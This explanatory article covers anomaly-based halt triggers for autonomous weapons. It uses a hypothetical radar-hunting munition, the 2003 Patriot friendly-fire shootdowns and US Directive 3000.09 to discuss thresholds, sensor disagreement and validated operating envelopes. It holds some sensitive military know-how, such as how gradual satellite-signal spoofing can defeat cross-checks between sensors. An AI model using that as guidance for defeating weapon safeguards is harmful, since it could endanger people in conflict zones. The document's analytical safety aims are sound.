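# Anomaly triggers that halt autonomous weapon engagements: definition and detection

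## What a halt trigger is

A halt trigger is a measured quantity, a threshold and a rule that together stop an autonomous weapon's attack until a person re-approves it. It is designed for conditions in which nobody tested the weapon, such as an unfamiliar landscape, a jammed navigation signal or a type of vehicle that was not in the tests. Civil aviation and automated driving use similar rules, and some of the vocabulary comes from those fields.

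### Autonomous weapons

Under US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) quotes, a weapon system is autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose its own targets and attack them with no more intervention from an operator. The legal scholar Sari (2026) points out that the directive defines an operator as a person, so approval by a second computer program would not count as intervention. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes two related categories. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or the specific group of targets, that a person has selected. A supervised autonomous weapon selects targets itself while an operator watches and can stop it.

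Other bodies set nearly the same boundary. On 4 September 2026 a United Nations group of government experts adopted a characterization by consensus, and EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) stresses that it depends on what a system can do. In an automatic United Nations transcript of the session, the chair explains that the wording still covers a weapon if people name only a class of targets and the weapon picks the individual objects.

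None of this requires advanced software. *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a report by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), cites a count of 154 weapon systems with some autonomy in targeting, 49 of which met the ICRC's definition of autonomous. Most of those in use ran on simple fixed rules and defended ships or bases against incoming missiles and shells. A few were loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they detect a target, then dive into it. Israel's Harpy has targeted radars this way since the early 1990s.

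The person who launches an autonomous weapon does not know which object it will strike, or exactly when and where. So nobody can check at launch whether conditions during the strike will resemble those in the tests.

### An engagement, step by step

An engagement is the sequence from detecting a possible target to striking it. For example, a hypothetical loitering munition might be ordered to search a 5 km by 5 km area for enemy radars for at most 30 minutes. It has a camera and a radio receiver that compares emissions with stored radar signatures. Radars are a fairly easy case. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) contrasts military radars, which are military objects by nature, with a civilian bus that temporarily carries soldiers but returns to ordinary use before the weapon arrives.

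1. Activation. A person sets the square, the time limit and the list of permitted radar types, then launches. Halting here just means not launching.
2. Search. The munition flies to the square and sweeps it. A halt costs fuel and time.
3. Tracking. Software joins successive detections into a track, the record a sensor system keeps of one moving object, with its position, speed and assigned identity. (A parked radar gets a track too.) If the software merges two objects into one track, every later step inherits the mistake.
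4. Identification. The munition compares the track with its list of permitted targets.
5. Selection. It settles on one track to attack. A halt at this stage still leaves it circling, with nothing lost.
6. Attack. It dives. For some seconds it can still pull up; below a certain height it cannot, and from there on no trigger makes any difference.

The camera helps identify targets through a neural-network classifier, a program with many adjustable numbers that engineers tune on labelled example images until its answers match the labels. The classifier gives each new image a score for every category on its list, and users commonly read the highest score, such as 0.94 for "radar vehicle", as its confidence. Such models are narrow. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* explains that software running aboard a weapon needs a small, well-bounded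 function, much narrower than a chatbot's.

A munition gets its best evidence about a target at the end of its approach. From 2 km up, a radar is only a few pixels in the camera image, and by the time the camera can make out an antenna, the munition may have only seconds left to pull up. Some weapons leave almost no time to halt. CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), by former US deputy defence secretary Robert Work, describes a bomb that releases 40 submunitions, each of which finds its own armoured vehicle within seconds. Work argues that having a person watch each one would take 40 operators per bomb, and that a blanket requirement for real-time supervision is unrealistic. An automatic trigger would remove the need for those operators, but it would still have only seconds to act.

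### The parts of a trigger

Suppose the munition works out its position in two ways, from satellite signals and from motion sensors that add up its own movements since launch. A trigger on these might look like this:

- the quantity measured is the distance between the two estimates;
- the threshold is 150 m;
- the reading must stay above the threshold for two seconds;
- the response is to break off, climb and wait for the operator.

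People tend to forget persistence, the length of time a disagreement must last before the trigger fires. Without it, a glitch of a tenth of a second would end an attack. But waiting uses up time the weapon may not have. If the dive lasts ten seconds and the munition needs the last three to pull out, the trigger must fire by the seventh second. With a persistence requirement of two seconds, it can catch only a disagreement that begins in the first five.

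The response to a trigger depends on whether the weapon can reach an operator. Directive 3000.09 calls for a weapon that cannot keep to its operator's intentions to end the engagement or get further input, and without a radio link it can only end the engagement. After the 1991 Gulf War the United States developed LOCAAS, a small munition for hunting missile launchers. It could fly up to 70 miles and then search 62 square miles, or a larger area when the target was closer. The tests succeeded, but according to CNAS, defence leaders never fielded it because they worried about strikes on the wrong objects, a risk that grew with the area and length of the search. A data link could have eased the worry, but it would have added cost and given an enemy a new weakness to exploit.

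A supervisor with a stop button may not be able to halt a failing weapon in time. According to the ICRC's 2019 report, a supervisor needs awareness of the situation, enough time, and a means of intervening. Awareness is usually the hardest to achieve, since a failing weapon may look exactly like a working one from a distance. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) attributes much of the danger to the time between the start of a failure and a person's correction of it, during which an autonomous weapon could keep attacking until it runs out of ammunition. A halt trigger shortens that interval when it fires, after which the weapon is in effect semi-autonomous and does nothing further without approval.

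### What counts as an anomaly

The validated envelope is the set of conditions in which the weapon was tested and approved for use. It covers terrain, weather, target types, enemy interference and the state of the weapon itself. The Congressional Research Service notes that, under the US directive, a system must be tested again if its operating state changes, for instance through machine learning. A munition with new software is therefore outside its envelope even over terrain where it was tested before.

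Automated driving has a related term, the operational design domain, which is a written specification of the conditions in which an automated system is meant to work. These conditions can differ from those in which the system was tested. For example, a specification may list "open farmland" when testers flew the system over only two ranges in the same dry summer.

An anomaly is any condition outside the validated envelope, whether or not the weapon detects it. For example, if every test flight took place over bare ground, an anomaly begins as soon as snow settles on the square. The munition has no snow gauge, and its clock, receiver, camera and position estimates may all read normally.

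Designers can make anomalies rarer by choosing where a weapon operates. The American CAPTOR mine, which entered service in 1979, lay in deep water and listened only for submarines. There were no civilian objects there for it to mistake for a target, and friendly submarines knew where the mines were. A weapon used in inhabited countryside would meet far more conditions that its tests did not cover.

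### Limits, disagreements and unfamiliar inputs

The simplest triggers check a limit that an instrument can read. The munition halts when 30 minutes have passed, or when its position falls outside the square. Time and place are easy to measure, and they often stand in for something that is hard to measure. A truck-mounted radar driving at 30 km/h crosses 5 km in ten minutes, so the age of a sighting is a rough guide to whether the target is still there. Just Security gives the example of drones sent against a particular formation of tanks that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes before. By the time they arrive, the tanks have scattered, and it is unclear whether the original approval covers each tank separately. A ten-minute limit on the age of the sighting would have stopped the attack. Checking target type is also simple, since it only compares a name against a list, but the name comes from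 the recognition software, so the check is only as good as that identification.

Another kind of trigger fires when sources disagree. For example, if the receiver matches a radar signature but the camera shows an empty barn roof, the munition halts without having to establish which is wrong. In air defence, one of the sources is often identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. A missing reply does not prove that an aircraft is hostile, because equipment breaks, and in 2003 American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two allied aircraft. Comparison works only as long as the sources fail separately. In a common-mode failure, one cause corrupts several supposedly independent sensors or checks in the same way. If the munition regularly resets its motion sensors from the satellite signal, an enemy who shifts that signal slowly enough will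 shift both position estimates together. The distance between them will stay near zero while the munition drifts out of its square.

That leaves inputs unlike anything the weapon's software has processed before. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained and tested on and the data it receives in use. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection methods score how unlike the training data an input is, and a trigger can halt the attack when the score passes a threshold. OOD detection is the only one of these checks that might react to snow itself. It is also the hardest to interpret, because the score depends on which features the method compares. An image may differ from the training images in brightness, which hardly matters, or resemble them closely but show a kind of vehicle that none of them contained.

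A list of permitted targets does not do the job of a halt trigger. According to Work, such lists are a safeguard because the weapon will not attack a potential target that is not in the library. That holds when the weapon correctly compares what it detects with the library. But a classifier with five categories will divide its score among those five even when the picture shows something else, and may well give most of the score to "radar vehicle".

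### Four outcomes

At any moment the munition is inside or outside its validated envelope, and it halts or carries on.

| | The munition halts | The munition carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the envelope | Correct halt. A jammer has pushed the satellite position 400 m off, the two estimates part, and the attack stops. | Missed anomaly. Snow has fallen, no test covered snow, and no reading crosses its threshold. |
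| Inside the envelope | False halt. Low sun, which the tests covered, washes out the camera image for a few seconds. Camera and receiver disagree, and the attack on a real radar stops. | Correct continuation. Weather, navigation and radar are all as in the tests, and the attack proceeds. |

"Correct" here describes the trigger's decision, not the strike. If the munition identified 97% of objects correctly in its tests, it will still misidentify about 3% inside the envelope, as the officials who approved it knew. A trigger that lets one of these ordinary recognition errors through has still continued the engagement correctly, and the remedy is a better classifier or a stricter approval. The 97% figure does not apply outside the envelope, where nobody has measured the rate. It could be the same, or it could be 40%.

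The test record determines whether a strike on a civilian weather radar counts as a recognition error or a missed anomaly. If the testers flew the munition against weather radars and found that it mistook one in 50 for a military radar, the strike is a recognition error at a known rate. If they never included weather radars, it is a missed anomaly.

A munition whose triggers miss an anomaly, such as snow it was never tested over, may still hit the right radar, and the log will show a success. A commander who judges the triggers by counting bad strikes will therefore undercount the anomalies the triggers missed, whereas every halt is reported to a person who can investigate it.

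A false halt is a halt when nothing relevant was wrong, but relevance can be hard to settle. If the air is one degree colder than in any test, the munition is strictly outside its tested envelope, yet most operators would call a halt on those grounds a nuisance, and they would probably be right. At 20 degrees colder, with weaker batteries and ice on the lens, they might be wrong. Operators cannot tell from the test record at what point in between the cold starts to matter.

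Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. Lowering the position trigger's threshold from 150 m to 50 m catches smaller deceptions but also stops more attacks over harmless drift. At 500 m, the trigger seldom stops an attack, even when the munition is well outside its square. The best threshold depends on how serious each mistake is and how often anomalies occur.

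## The Patriot shootdowns of two allied aircraft in 2003

The Patriot is the US Army's main air and missile defence system. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq it shot down two friendly aircraft eleven days apart, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three crew members. In both cases there was evidence that the target was not an enemy missile, but nothing connected that evidence to the decision to fire.

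A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station on a truck and several launchers. Two soldiers in the control station watch the radar tracks on screens. The computer classifies each track by features such as altitude, speed and path, and displays the result as a symbol. Several batteries report to a battalion command post. In semi-automatic mode a battery cannot fire until an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it a supervised autonomous weapon.

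### An automatic mode from an older system

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system from the early 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. Safeguard's software ran most of the battle once a person had given the go-ahead, which was reasonable for the first salvo of a nuclear war. Patriot operates at much lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft and radar clutter, where objects are far easier to misidentify.

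Early studies that Hawley worked on found the automatic mode "brittle", meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. Operators had to handle such cases themselves, if they had the time and skill, but the mode gave them few points at which to influence an engagement. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews in its guidance not to use the automatic mode.

The 1991 Gulf War changed that, because crews did not have time to engage Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles by hand. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but the Army left the war confident in the automatic mode and then reduced the experience and training of its crews. Hawley described the dangers in a 1992 working paper. Twelve years later, a specialist on the Army's investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq.

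*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that the Army had also seen the software misclassify tracks in a series of operational tests. Upgrades did not fully correct the fault, and information about it did not reach crew training. Developers assumed that operators would compensate for it but never tested whether they could.

Patriot's job in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles, not aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary. It could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar transmissions. In each shootdown, the screen showed one of these two kinds of missile, but the only object there was a friendly aircraft.

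### The Tornado, 22 March

*Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) is the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the RAF board of inquiry. The Tornado, the second of a pair, was returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. At 23:48 GMT on 22 March, early on 23 March in Kuwait, it had just begun its descent and was at nearly 18,000 feet. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an IFF query, got no answer and launched. They followed the self-defence rules then in force, and a human made the decision to fire.

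The software classified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they were based on the many types available worldwide, and a Tornado descending towards its own runway met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. Tighter criteria would have risked missing an unexpected type of missile if Iraq had acquired one.

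The board found no firm evidence that the Tornado answered any IFF query during the mission, although ground crew had tested its encrypted reply, called Mode 4, before the engines started and the navigator had checked the switches in flight. The board concluded that the aircraft's IFF had a fault, most likely a power supply failure that the cockpit might not have displayed. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, but the battery did not have the Mode 1 codes loaded. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, though loading them would have made no difference if the power failure had disabled the whole transponder.

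The Army already had reason to doubt that a missing transponder reply meant an aircraft was hostile. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* reports that, according to a postwar internal briefing, earlier exercises in the region had positively identified too few aircraft, and too many queries could overload a transponder.

The battery also lacked its communications equipment, which was still on its way from the United States. It reached battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and had no view of the wider air picture. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, points out that the missing data link would normally have delivered the Mode 1 codes as well, so the delay left the crew with only Mode 4 for identifying friendly aircraft. McCarthy thinks a voice query through the relay would have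 taken too long to help.

The Ministry of Defence says the crew had about one minute to act, but Hawley says less than ten seconds. They may be counting from different moments. The board thought that if the crew had delayed firing, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A persistence requirement would have imposed such a delay. With a minute available, a crew could perhaps have waited 20 seconds, but with ten seconds it could hardly have waited at all, and a real anti-radiation missile would have kept coming. The Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had spent little time on recognising false alarms.

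| Evidence of an anomaly | Who or what held it | Why it stopped nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The Tornado's IFF had failed. | The faulty equipment itself | The cockpit probably gave no warning, so the crew did not use the procedures for flying without IFF. |
| Silence was a poor sign of an enemy. | The Army, from earlier exercises | The software still counted silence towards "missile". |
| The battery had no Mode 1 codes and no data link. | The battery and its battalion | The self-defence rules let the crew fire without them. |
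| Friendly aircraft were returning to Ali Al Salem. | Air commanders | The battery could not see their air picture, and the published routes took no account of where the Patriots stood. |
| The flight path would soon have stopped resembling a missile's. | The battery's radar, given more time | The crew fired first. |

US Central Command, which ran the war, called the Tornado shootdown "perceived self-defense" and found no negligence by the crew, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

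The easiest anomaly in the table to measure was the state of the battery. A trigger could count the working sources of identification and forbid firing when only one is left. During the engagement, though, that would have forced a choice between trusting a single source and risking a hit. It would have been better to apply the trigger before the battery went on watch, when commanders could weigh the battery's isolation against the need to protect the troops it was covering. The Army briefing similarly urged every effort to avoid "autonomous fire units", batteries that operate alone.

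### The F-16, 24 March

Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar and hurt nobody, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. Government Executive reports that the crew had left the battery on automatic while they took cover, and that the radar had mistaken the aircraft for an enemy. In the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*, former Pentagon test director Philip Coyle said that the pilot may have mistaken the battery for an Iraqi one and had done the right thing.

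Other pilots found a less violent way to stop Patriot. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile Battery Fought Each Other* quotes the historian Benjamin Lambeth on aircrews who called the AWACS radar planes and begged them to make a battery break its lock. This kind of halt depended on the targeted pilot noticing the lock and asking for help, and on someone being able to reach the battery. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado would have been hard to reach in time.

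### The F/A-18, 2 April

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders apparently wanted a "second look" before any launch. According to Hawley, they had the batteries put their launchers on standby. The radar and software stayed in automatic mode, but nothing could fire until a launcher returned to "ready". Unlike a halt trigger, standby did not depend on any measurement. It blocked every shot, including shots at real missiles, until somebody lifted it. Lifting it restored the software's ability to fire but did not approve an attack on a particular track.

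On 2 April two F/A-18s passed near Karbala, in central Iraq, on their way back to the carrier *Kitty Hawk*. According to Central Command's findings, summarised in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook an F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and told the battalion command post, which marked its path as a missile track. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, also reported a missile, which it judged was aimed at itself. Each report made the other units more confident. The tactical director, the officer in charge at the command post, then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready."

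Hawley says the officer only wanted to prepare. He either did not know or did not remember that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher would fire at once. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) reports that two PAC-3 interceptors, which destroy a target by hitting it directly, killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

According to Central Command, operators mistook the aircraft for a missile. Hawley, however, says that the radar track was false, that there was no missile, and that investigators later attributed the track to electromagnetic interference. He says the interceptor turned on its seeker near the predicted intercept point, searched for a ballistic missile and found the F/A-18.

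Postol, an MIT professor, suggested in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft* how both could be partly right. A radar calculates distance from the time an echo takes to return. Suppose a second Patriot radar nearby illuminates the same aircraft, and the echo of its signal reaches the first radar 0.1 milliseconds after the first radar's own echo. Light travels 30 km in that time, and the first radar halves this to allow for the round trip, so it shows a ghost about 15 km beyond the aircraft. The ghost also appears higher because it is further along the same upward line of sight. For some aircraft altitudes and distances between radars, the ghost's speed and descent would closely match those of a short-range ballistic missile.

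If Postol's guess is right, the two batteries may have agreed because the radars were corrupting one another's tracks, a common-mode failure. The defence analyst John Pike told MIT Technology Review that the Army had never planned to operate so many Patriot batteries so close together. In that case, the density of radars would have been an anomaly that no battery could detect from its own screen.

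Patriot units had seen false missile tracks before the war. Riggs (2004) bases *Blue On Blue* on his time as a television reporter embedded with the battalion and on unnamed Army sources. In Kuwait, before the invasion, he saw soldiers preparing for an incoming missile when an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in and shouted at them not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs they had nearly shot down an F-18. According to an internal Army report, a battery in Jordan had also seen false missile tracks before the war, and nobody had passed the information to Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

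According to Riggs's sources, a tab on the console would have shown whether the target was moving like a missile or an aircraft, but the interceptors had launched before anyone could check it. About 100 miles further south, another battery's screen showed White's lead aircraft as a ballistic missile. Its officers also had orders to launch, but they had more time, waited to examine the flight data and did not fire. The next day, the screen at the battery that had shot White down showed 15 missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with the command post and had the authority to fire, but its officers no longer trusted the system and held back.

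The southern battery's decision to hold fire also bears on Postol's explanation. A ghost track that perfectly mimicked a missile would have had a missile's speed, so the tab would have seemed to confirm that it was one. If the flight data did persuade the officers not to fire, at least some of these tracks looked different from those of real missiles.

| Evidence of an anomaly | Who or what held it | Why it stopped nothing |
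|---|---|---|
| False missile tracks had appeared before the invasion. | Patriot units in Jordan and Kuwait | The warning from Jordan did not reach the Marines' Patriot units, and Raytheon's trainer could not reproduce the fault. |
| A Patriot had already misclassified a Tornado. | Commanders throughout the theatre | They put launchers on standby, which left the classification software as it was. |
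| The track's speed was open to checking. | A tab on the battery's console | The interceptors left before anyone checked it. |
| Several radars may have been interfering with one another. | Nobody at the time | Operators took the second report as confirmation. |
| A launcher on "ready" would fire at once. | The batteries' mode setting | The tactical director did not know or did not remember. |

### Rare errors across 41,000 flights

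The Defense Science Board counted 41,000 coalition flights and about 60 Patriot fire units, 40 of them American. It concluded that there were millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft, so even very unlikely failures could cause a shootdown. If every unit had seen every flight once, there would have been 2.46 million observations. At one fatal error per million observations, the expected number of shootdowns would be two or three. Testers would need about three million independent observations without a fatal error to be 95% confident that the error rate was below one in a million.

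Patriot's friendly-fire rate depends on whether it is measured per friendly flight or per engagement. Patriot shot down about one in 20,000 friendly flights, but two of the 11 engagements by US units, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft. The rates differ so much because there were few enemy missiles to shoot at. The board puts the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles at 4,000 to one.

Suppose that the software recognised all nine ballistic missiles that Patriot engaged and wrongly showed a missile for one friendly flight in 10,000. It would then have shown about four false missiles alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of the missile symbols would have been wrong. The board says this way of operating was designed for heavy missile attack, when the same four errors would be a small share of hundreds of missile symbols. The actual proportion of false symbols in Iraq was probably higher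 than a third, since Riggs mentions hundreds of false tracks. False tracks also came in clusters, as when 15 appeared together, and an average rate per observation doesn't show this.

Holding fire was also risky, because a halt at the wrong moment could have let a ballistic missile through. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and the board judged eight of the engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. None of the missiles caused damage or deaths. Commanders wanted to intercept them at high altitude because they feared chemical warheads.

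### Whether the second engagement should have ended

An Army board of inquiry thought that the tactical director should have stopped the attack on the F/A-18 after the launch. Patriot operators can abort an interceptor in flight, and the board held that there was enough evidence at the time to do so. Hawley recounts that the board recommended a general officer reprimand, which he considered unwarranted and a clear case of hindsight bias. He argues that in both shootdowns the crews did what the Army had trained them to do, in a command climate that encouraged it and amid a widespread belief that the system was reliable.

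Central Command found that soldiers did not follow the proper procedures for bringing launchers to ready, according to *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a copy of a news report on NBC News Clone. But a Central Command spokeswoman told the Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted.

The southern battery's decision to hold fire supports the Army board's case, since it shows that officers could correctly doubt a missile symbol. But those officers had more time and were not under the predicted point of impact. White's father said that his son had radioed that he saw the launches, and that the interceptors destroyed the aircraft in less than ten seconds. It is a lot to expect the tactical director, in that time, to realise that his order had started a launch, doubt a track that two batteries had reported, and get an abort order through.

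The Army board's other findings support Hawley. The board criticised crew training for relying on rote drills and considered Patriot too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard. The clearest mistake came before the launch, when one order could mean either "prepare" or "fire", depending on a setting the officer did not have in mind.

### Later changes

The first change came after the second shootdown, when the Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to engage, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that this in effect stopped Patriot from defending against ballistic missiles, which often arrive too fast for a crew to ask permission. Luckily, no more ballistic missiles came. When he wrote in 2017, the Air Force still held the authority for every Patriot shot.

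Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes a later, more precise halt called Weapon Safe, which replaced the improvised use of standby. With it on, operators must explicitly consent to each target before the system attacks it, so preparing the launchers no longer amounts to an order to fire.

In 2006 the Army tested new software, Post-Deployment Build 6, that was meant to correct many of the faults found in Iraq. It also tried a fire coordination centre at battalion level, where a larger team would take over engagement decisions from the two soldiers in the truck. Hawley observed the test and found that simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft were still "all-too-frequent". He thought the crews were inadequately prepared, which made it hard to judge the software. He does not say whether the software included the tighter anti-radiation criteria that the RAF board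 had wanted.

The RAF commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure and a check with a control authority after every take-off. Either measure might have alerted the Tornado's crew that their aircraft was not responding to IFF signals. The Ministry of Defence said in May 2004 that the recommendations were being implemented.

Training changed less than the equipment did. The Army added scenarios like those of 2003 and taught trainees to question the system's classifications, but it did not make the courses much longer. After a later test, the Pentagon's test director, Michael Gilmore, said that Patriot required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. In 2017 Hawley wrote that incidents like those in Iraq still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events did not go as expected.

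## The US directive and the limits a weapon is approved for

The Patriot batteries had no rule requiring them to hold fire when the evidence about a target was poor. The US military has had a general rule of that kind since 2012, in Directive 3000.09. Under the second version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a weapon should complete its engagements within a timeframe, a geographic area and "other relevant environmental and operational constraints" that match what its commander and operators intend. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing.

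Suppose the radar-hunting munition described earlier has searched its 5 km square for 29 minutes and 50 seconds of its 30 minutes when it selects a radar that it needs another 20 seconds to reach. The clause requires it to complete the attack within the time limit, so it has to break off or ask for approval. To detect this, the munition has to compare the time left with the time the attack will take. A trigger that activated only when the 30 minutes were up would do so halfway through the attack, perhaps too late to pull out.

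The clause lacks most parts of a halt trigger. It specifies no quantity to measure other than time and area, no threshold, and no persistence requirement. The military service developing the weapon has to supply these and work out how the weapon will detect that it is "unable" to keep to its limits.

A bigger gap is that the limits come from the commander's intentions, not from tests. If snow settles on the square and the commander never considered snow, the attack may still match everything the commander intended, although the munition is outside its validated envelope. The directive does require combatant commanders, who run US operations in each region, to use weapons in a manner consistent with their testing and approval, and one could argue that no commander intends to use a weapon in untested conditions. But this duty falls on people, who would have to learn about the snow and know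 that the tests had not included it.

The directive's glossary lists jamming, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" among the causes of failure, so the policy also covers problems that nobody foresaw. The same entry defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting mission objectives, not as reaching the lowest possible risk by never engaging. The department therefore accepts some missed anomalies in exchange for fewer false halts, but it gives no number for either.

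### Who checks the clause

The clause applies to both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons, but senior officials check only some of them against it. Before formal development of an autonomous weapon, two under secretaries of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must verify that its design meets the clause. A second review, before fielding, covers performance under realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures. Its checklist does not repeat the clause, so the reviewers do not have to ask specifically about the halt rule. The testing that the directive requires of every weapon should still reveal a halt rule that never fires.

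Supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden attacks are exempt from both reviews if they target objects, not people. Patriot would probably qualify. Exempt weapons must still meet the clause, but lower-level officials approve them. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the senior reviews for other weapons in cases of urgent military need, but the clause still applies. The directive does not cover mines, so it would not apply to a weapon like CAPTOR.

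A weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, operational environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those that officials approved. These five categories are the closest the Department of Defense comes to describing a validated envelope. The directive sets no numerical threshold for "substantially," and the test concerns the environments for which planners intend the weapon, so it does not cover a change that happens during a flight.

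The department also requires a monitoring regime to be in place before a weapon enters service, to identify changes in its environment, data inputs and use that could contribute to failures. People do this monitoring between missions. If staff found from the logs of 50 flights that a new model of civilian truck was common in an area, they could order more tests or restrict the weapon's use there. Such monitoring could find anomalies that every trigger missed, but only after the weapon had encountered them.

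### Changes since 2012

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) contained an earlier form of the clause, which covered only time.

| Subject | 2012 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on an engagement | Timeframe | Timeframe, geographic area, and other environmental and operational constraints |
| If the weapon cannot keep to them | Terminate, or "seek" operator input before continuing | Terminate, or "obtain" operator input before continuing |
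| Strength of the assurance | Testing, training and doctrine "will ensure" compliance | They "will provide sufficient confidence" of it |
| Lost or degraded radio link | Semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms must not select new targets themselves | No equivalent rule |
| After the weapon enters service | New tests after changes to the system | New tests, and monitoring for changes in the environment |

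Under the 2012 clause alone, a munition that struck on schedule but 20 km outside its square would have complied. The added words rule this out. "Obtain" is also stricter than "seek", since a weapon could arguably have sought input, received none and carried on. The assurance is weaker than before but probably more realistic, because testers can need millions of observations to rule out a rare error, as the Patriot figures showed, and no test programme can ensure that a weapon will behave as intended against an enemy trying to prevent it.

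The missing rule on radio links is a loss for anyone who wants precise triggers, because a weapon can easily detect that its link has failed, and the 2012 text treated that failure as a reason to stop. The 2023 version instead exempts a semi-autonomous weapon from senior review only if it has no mode in which it is meant to work autonomously. Senior officials can therefore approve a drone that starts choosing its own targets when an enemy jams its link, which commanders may want against heavy jamming.

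The 2023 version may itself be out of date. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, of 5 June 2026, ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September. In July, Just Security published an argument that the directive's definitions needed an update but not an overhaul. There seems to have been no news of a replacement since August, but the department can reissue a directive without announcing it, so it is unclear whether the halting clause still stands in its 2023 form. Changing the clause would not take an act of Congress, because a directive is an internal order. A deputy secretary of defence approved both earlier versions.

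### Operational design domains

The phrase "environmental and operational constraints" is broad, and the directive does not list what it includes. Engineers who work on automated driving have a more developed way of specifying such constraints, called the operational design domain. Under J3016, a standard from the engineering body SAE International, this domain covers restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of particular traffic or road features. The domain of a motorway system might be divided motorways, in daylight, without snow, at speeds below 100 km/h.

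J3016 also describes what the car does at the edge of its domain. At Level 3, a person must be on standby, and the car must recognise that it is about to leave its domain and ask that person to take over in good time. At Level 4, the car must reach a safe state without help, for instance by pulling over. The directive's two options are roughly the same: the weapon asks an operator or abandons the attack.

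ISO 34503, a 2023 standard from the International Organization for Standardization, provides a vocabulary for these specifications. It groups conditions into scenery, such as types of road and junction; environmental conditions, such as rain, light and connectivity; and dynamic elements, meaning the surrounding traffic and the vehicle's own motion. Common terms let a developer and a regulator check the same entry against the same test. The scheme was written for road vehicles but transfers to weapons fairly well. A weapon's specification also needs entries for interference and deception, because an enemy will try to push the weapon out of its domain, which other road users do not usually do to a car.

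The munition's specification also needs a rule for conditions it doesn't mention. If it reads "no rain, wind below 40 km/h" and permits everything else, it permits flying through smoke from burning oil wells. If it forbids everything else, the munition can never fly, because no list covers every condition. The sensible rule for a weapon is close to the second, with people judging which omissions matter. The weapon can act on those judgements during an attack only if someone has turned them into conditions its sensors can measure.

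### A domain for a radar-hunting munition

Here is a possible specification, with illustrative limits, for the hypothetical munition, which carries a camera, a radio receiver, a satellite navigation receiver, motion sensors and a thermometer. "Measured" means an onboard instrument reads the condition more or less directly, "inferred" means software estimates it from something else, and "unknown" means the munition has no useful evidence about it.

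| Condition | Limit | On board | Basis and weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 30 minutes of searching | Measured | A clock, which gives no sign of changes on the ground |
| Area | The 5 km square | Measured | The position estimate; if this is wrong, so is the boundary |
| Target class | Two types of military radar | Inferred | Software labels the signal and the image, sometimes wrongly |
| Weather: temperature | −10 to 35 °C | Measured | A thermometer |
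| Weather: visibility | At least 3 km | Inferred | Contrast in the camera image, which is also low over a bare field |
| Weather: ground | No snow | Unknown | A bright image could mean snow, pale sand or strong sun |
| Clutter: signals | At most 20 transmitters in the radar band | Inferred | Software sorts pulses by source and may merge two sources into one |
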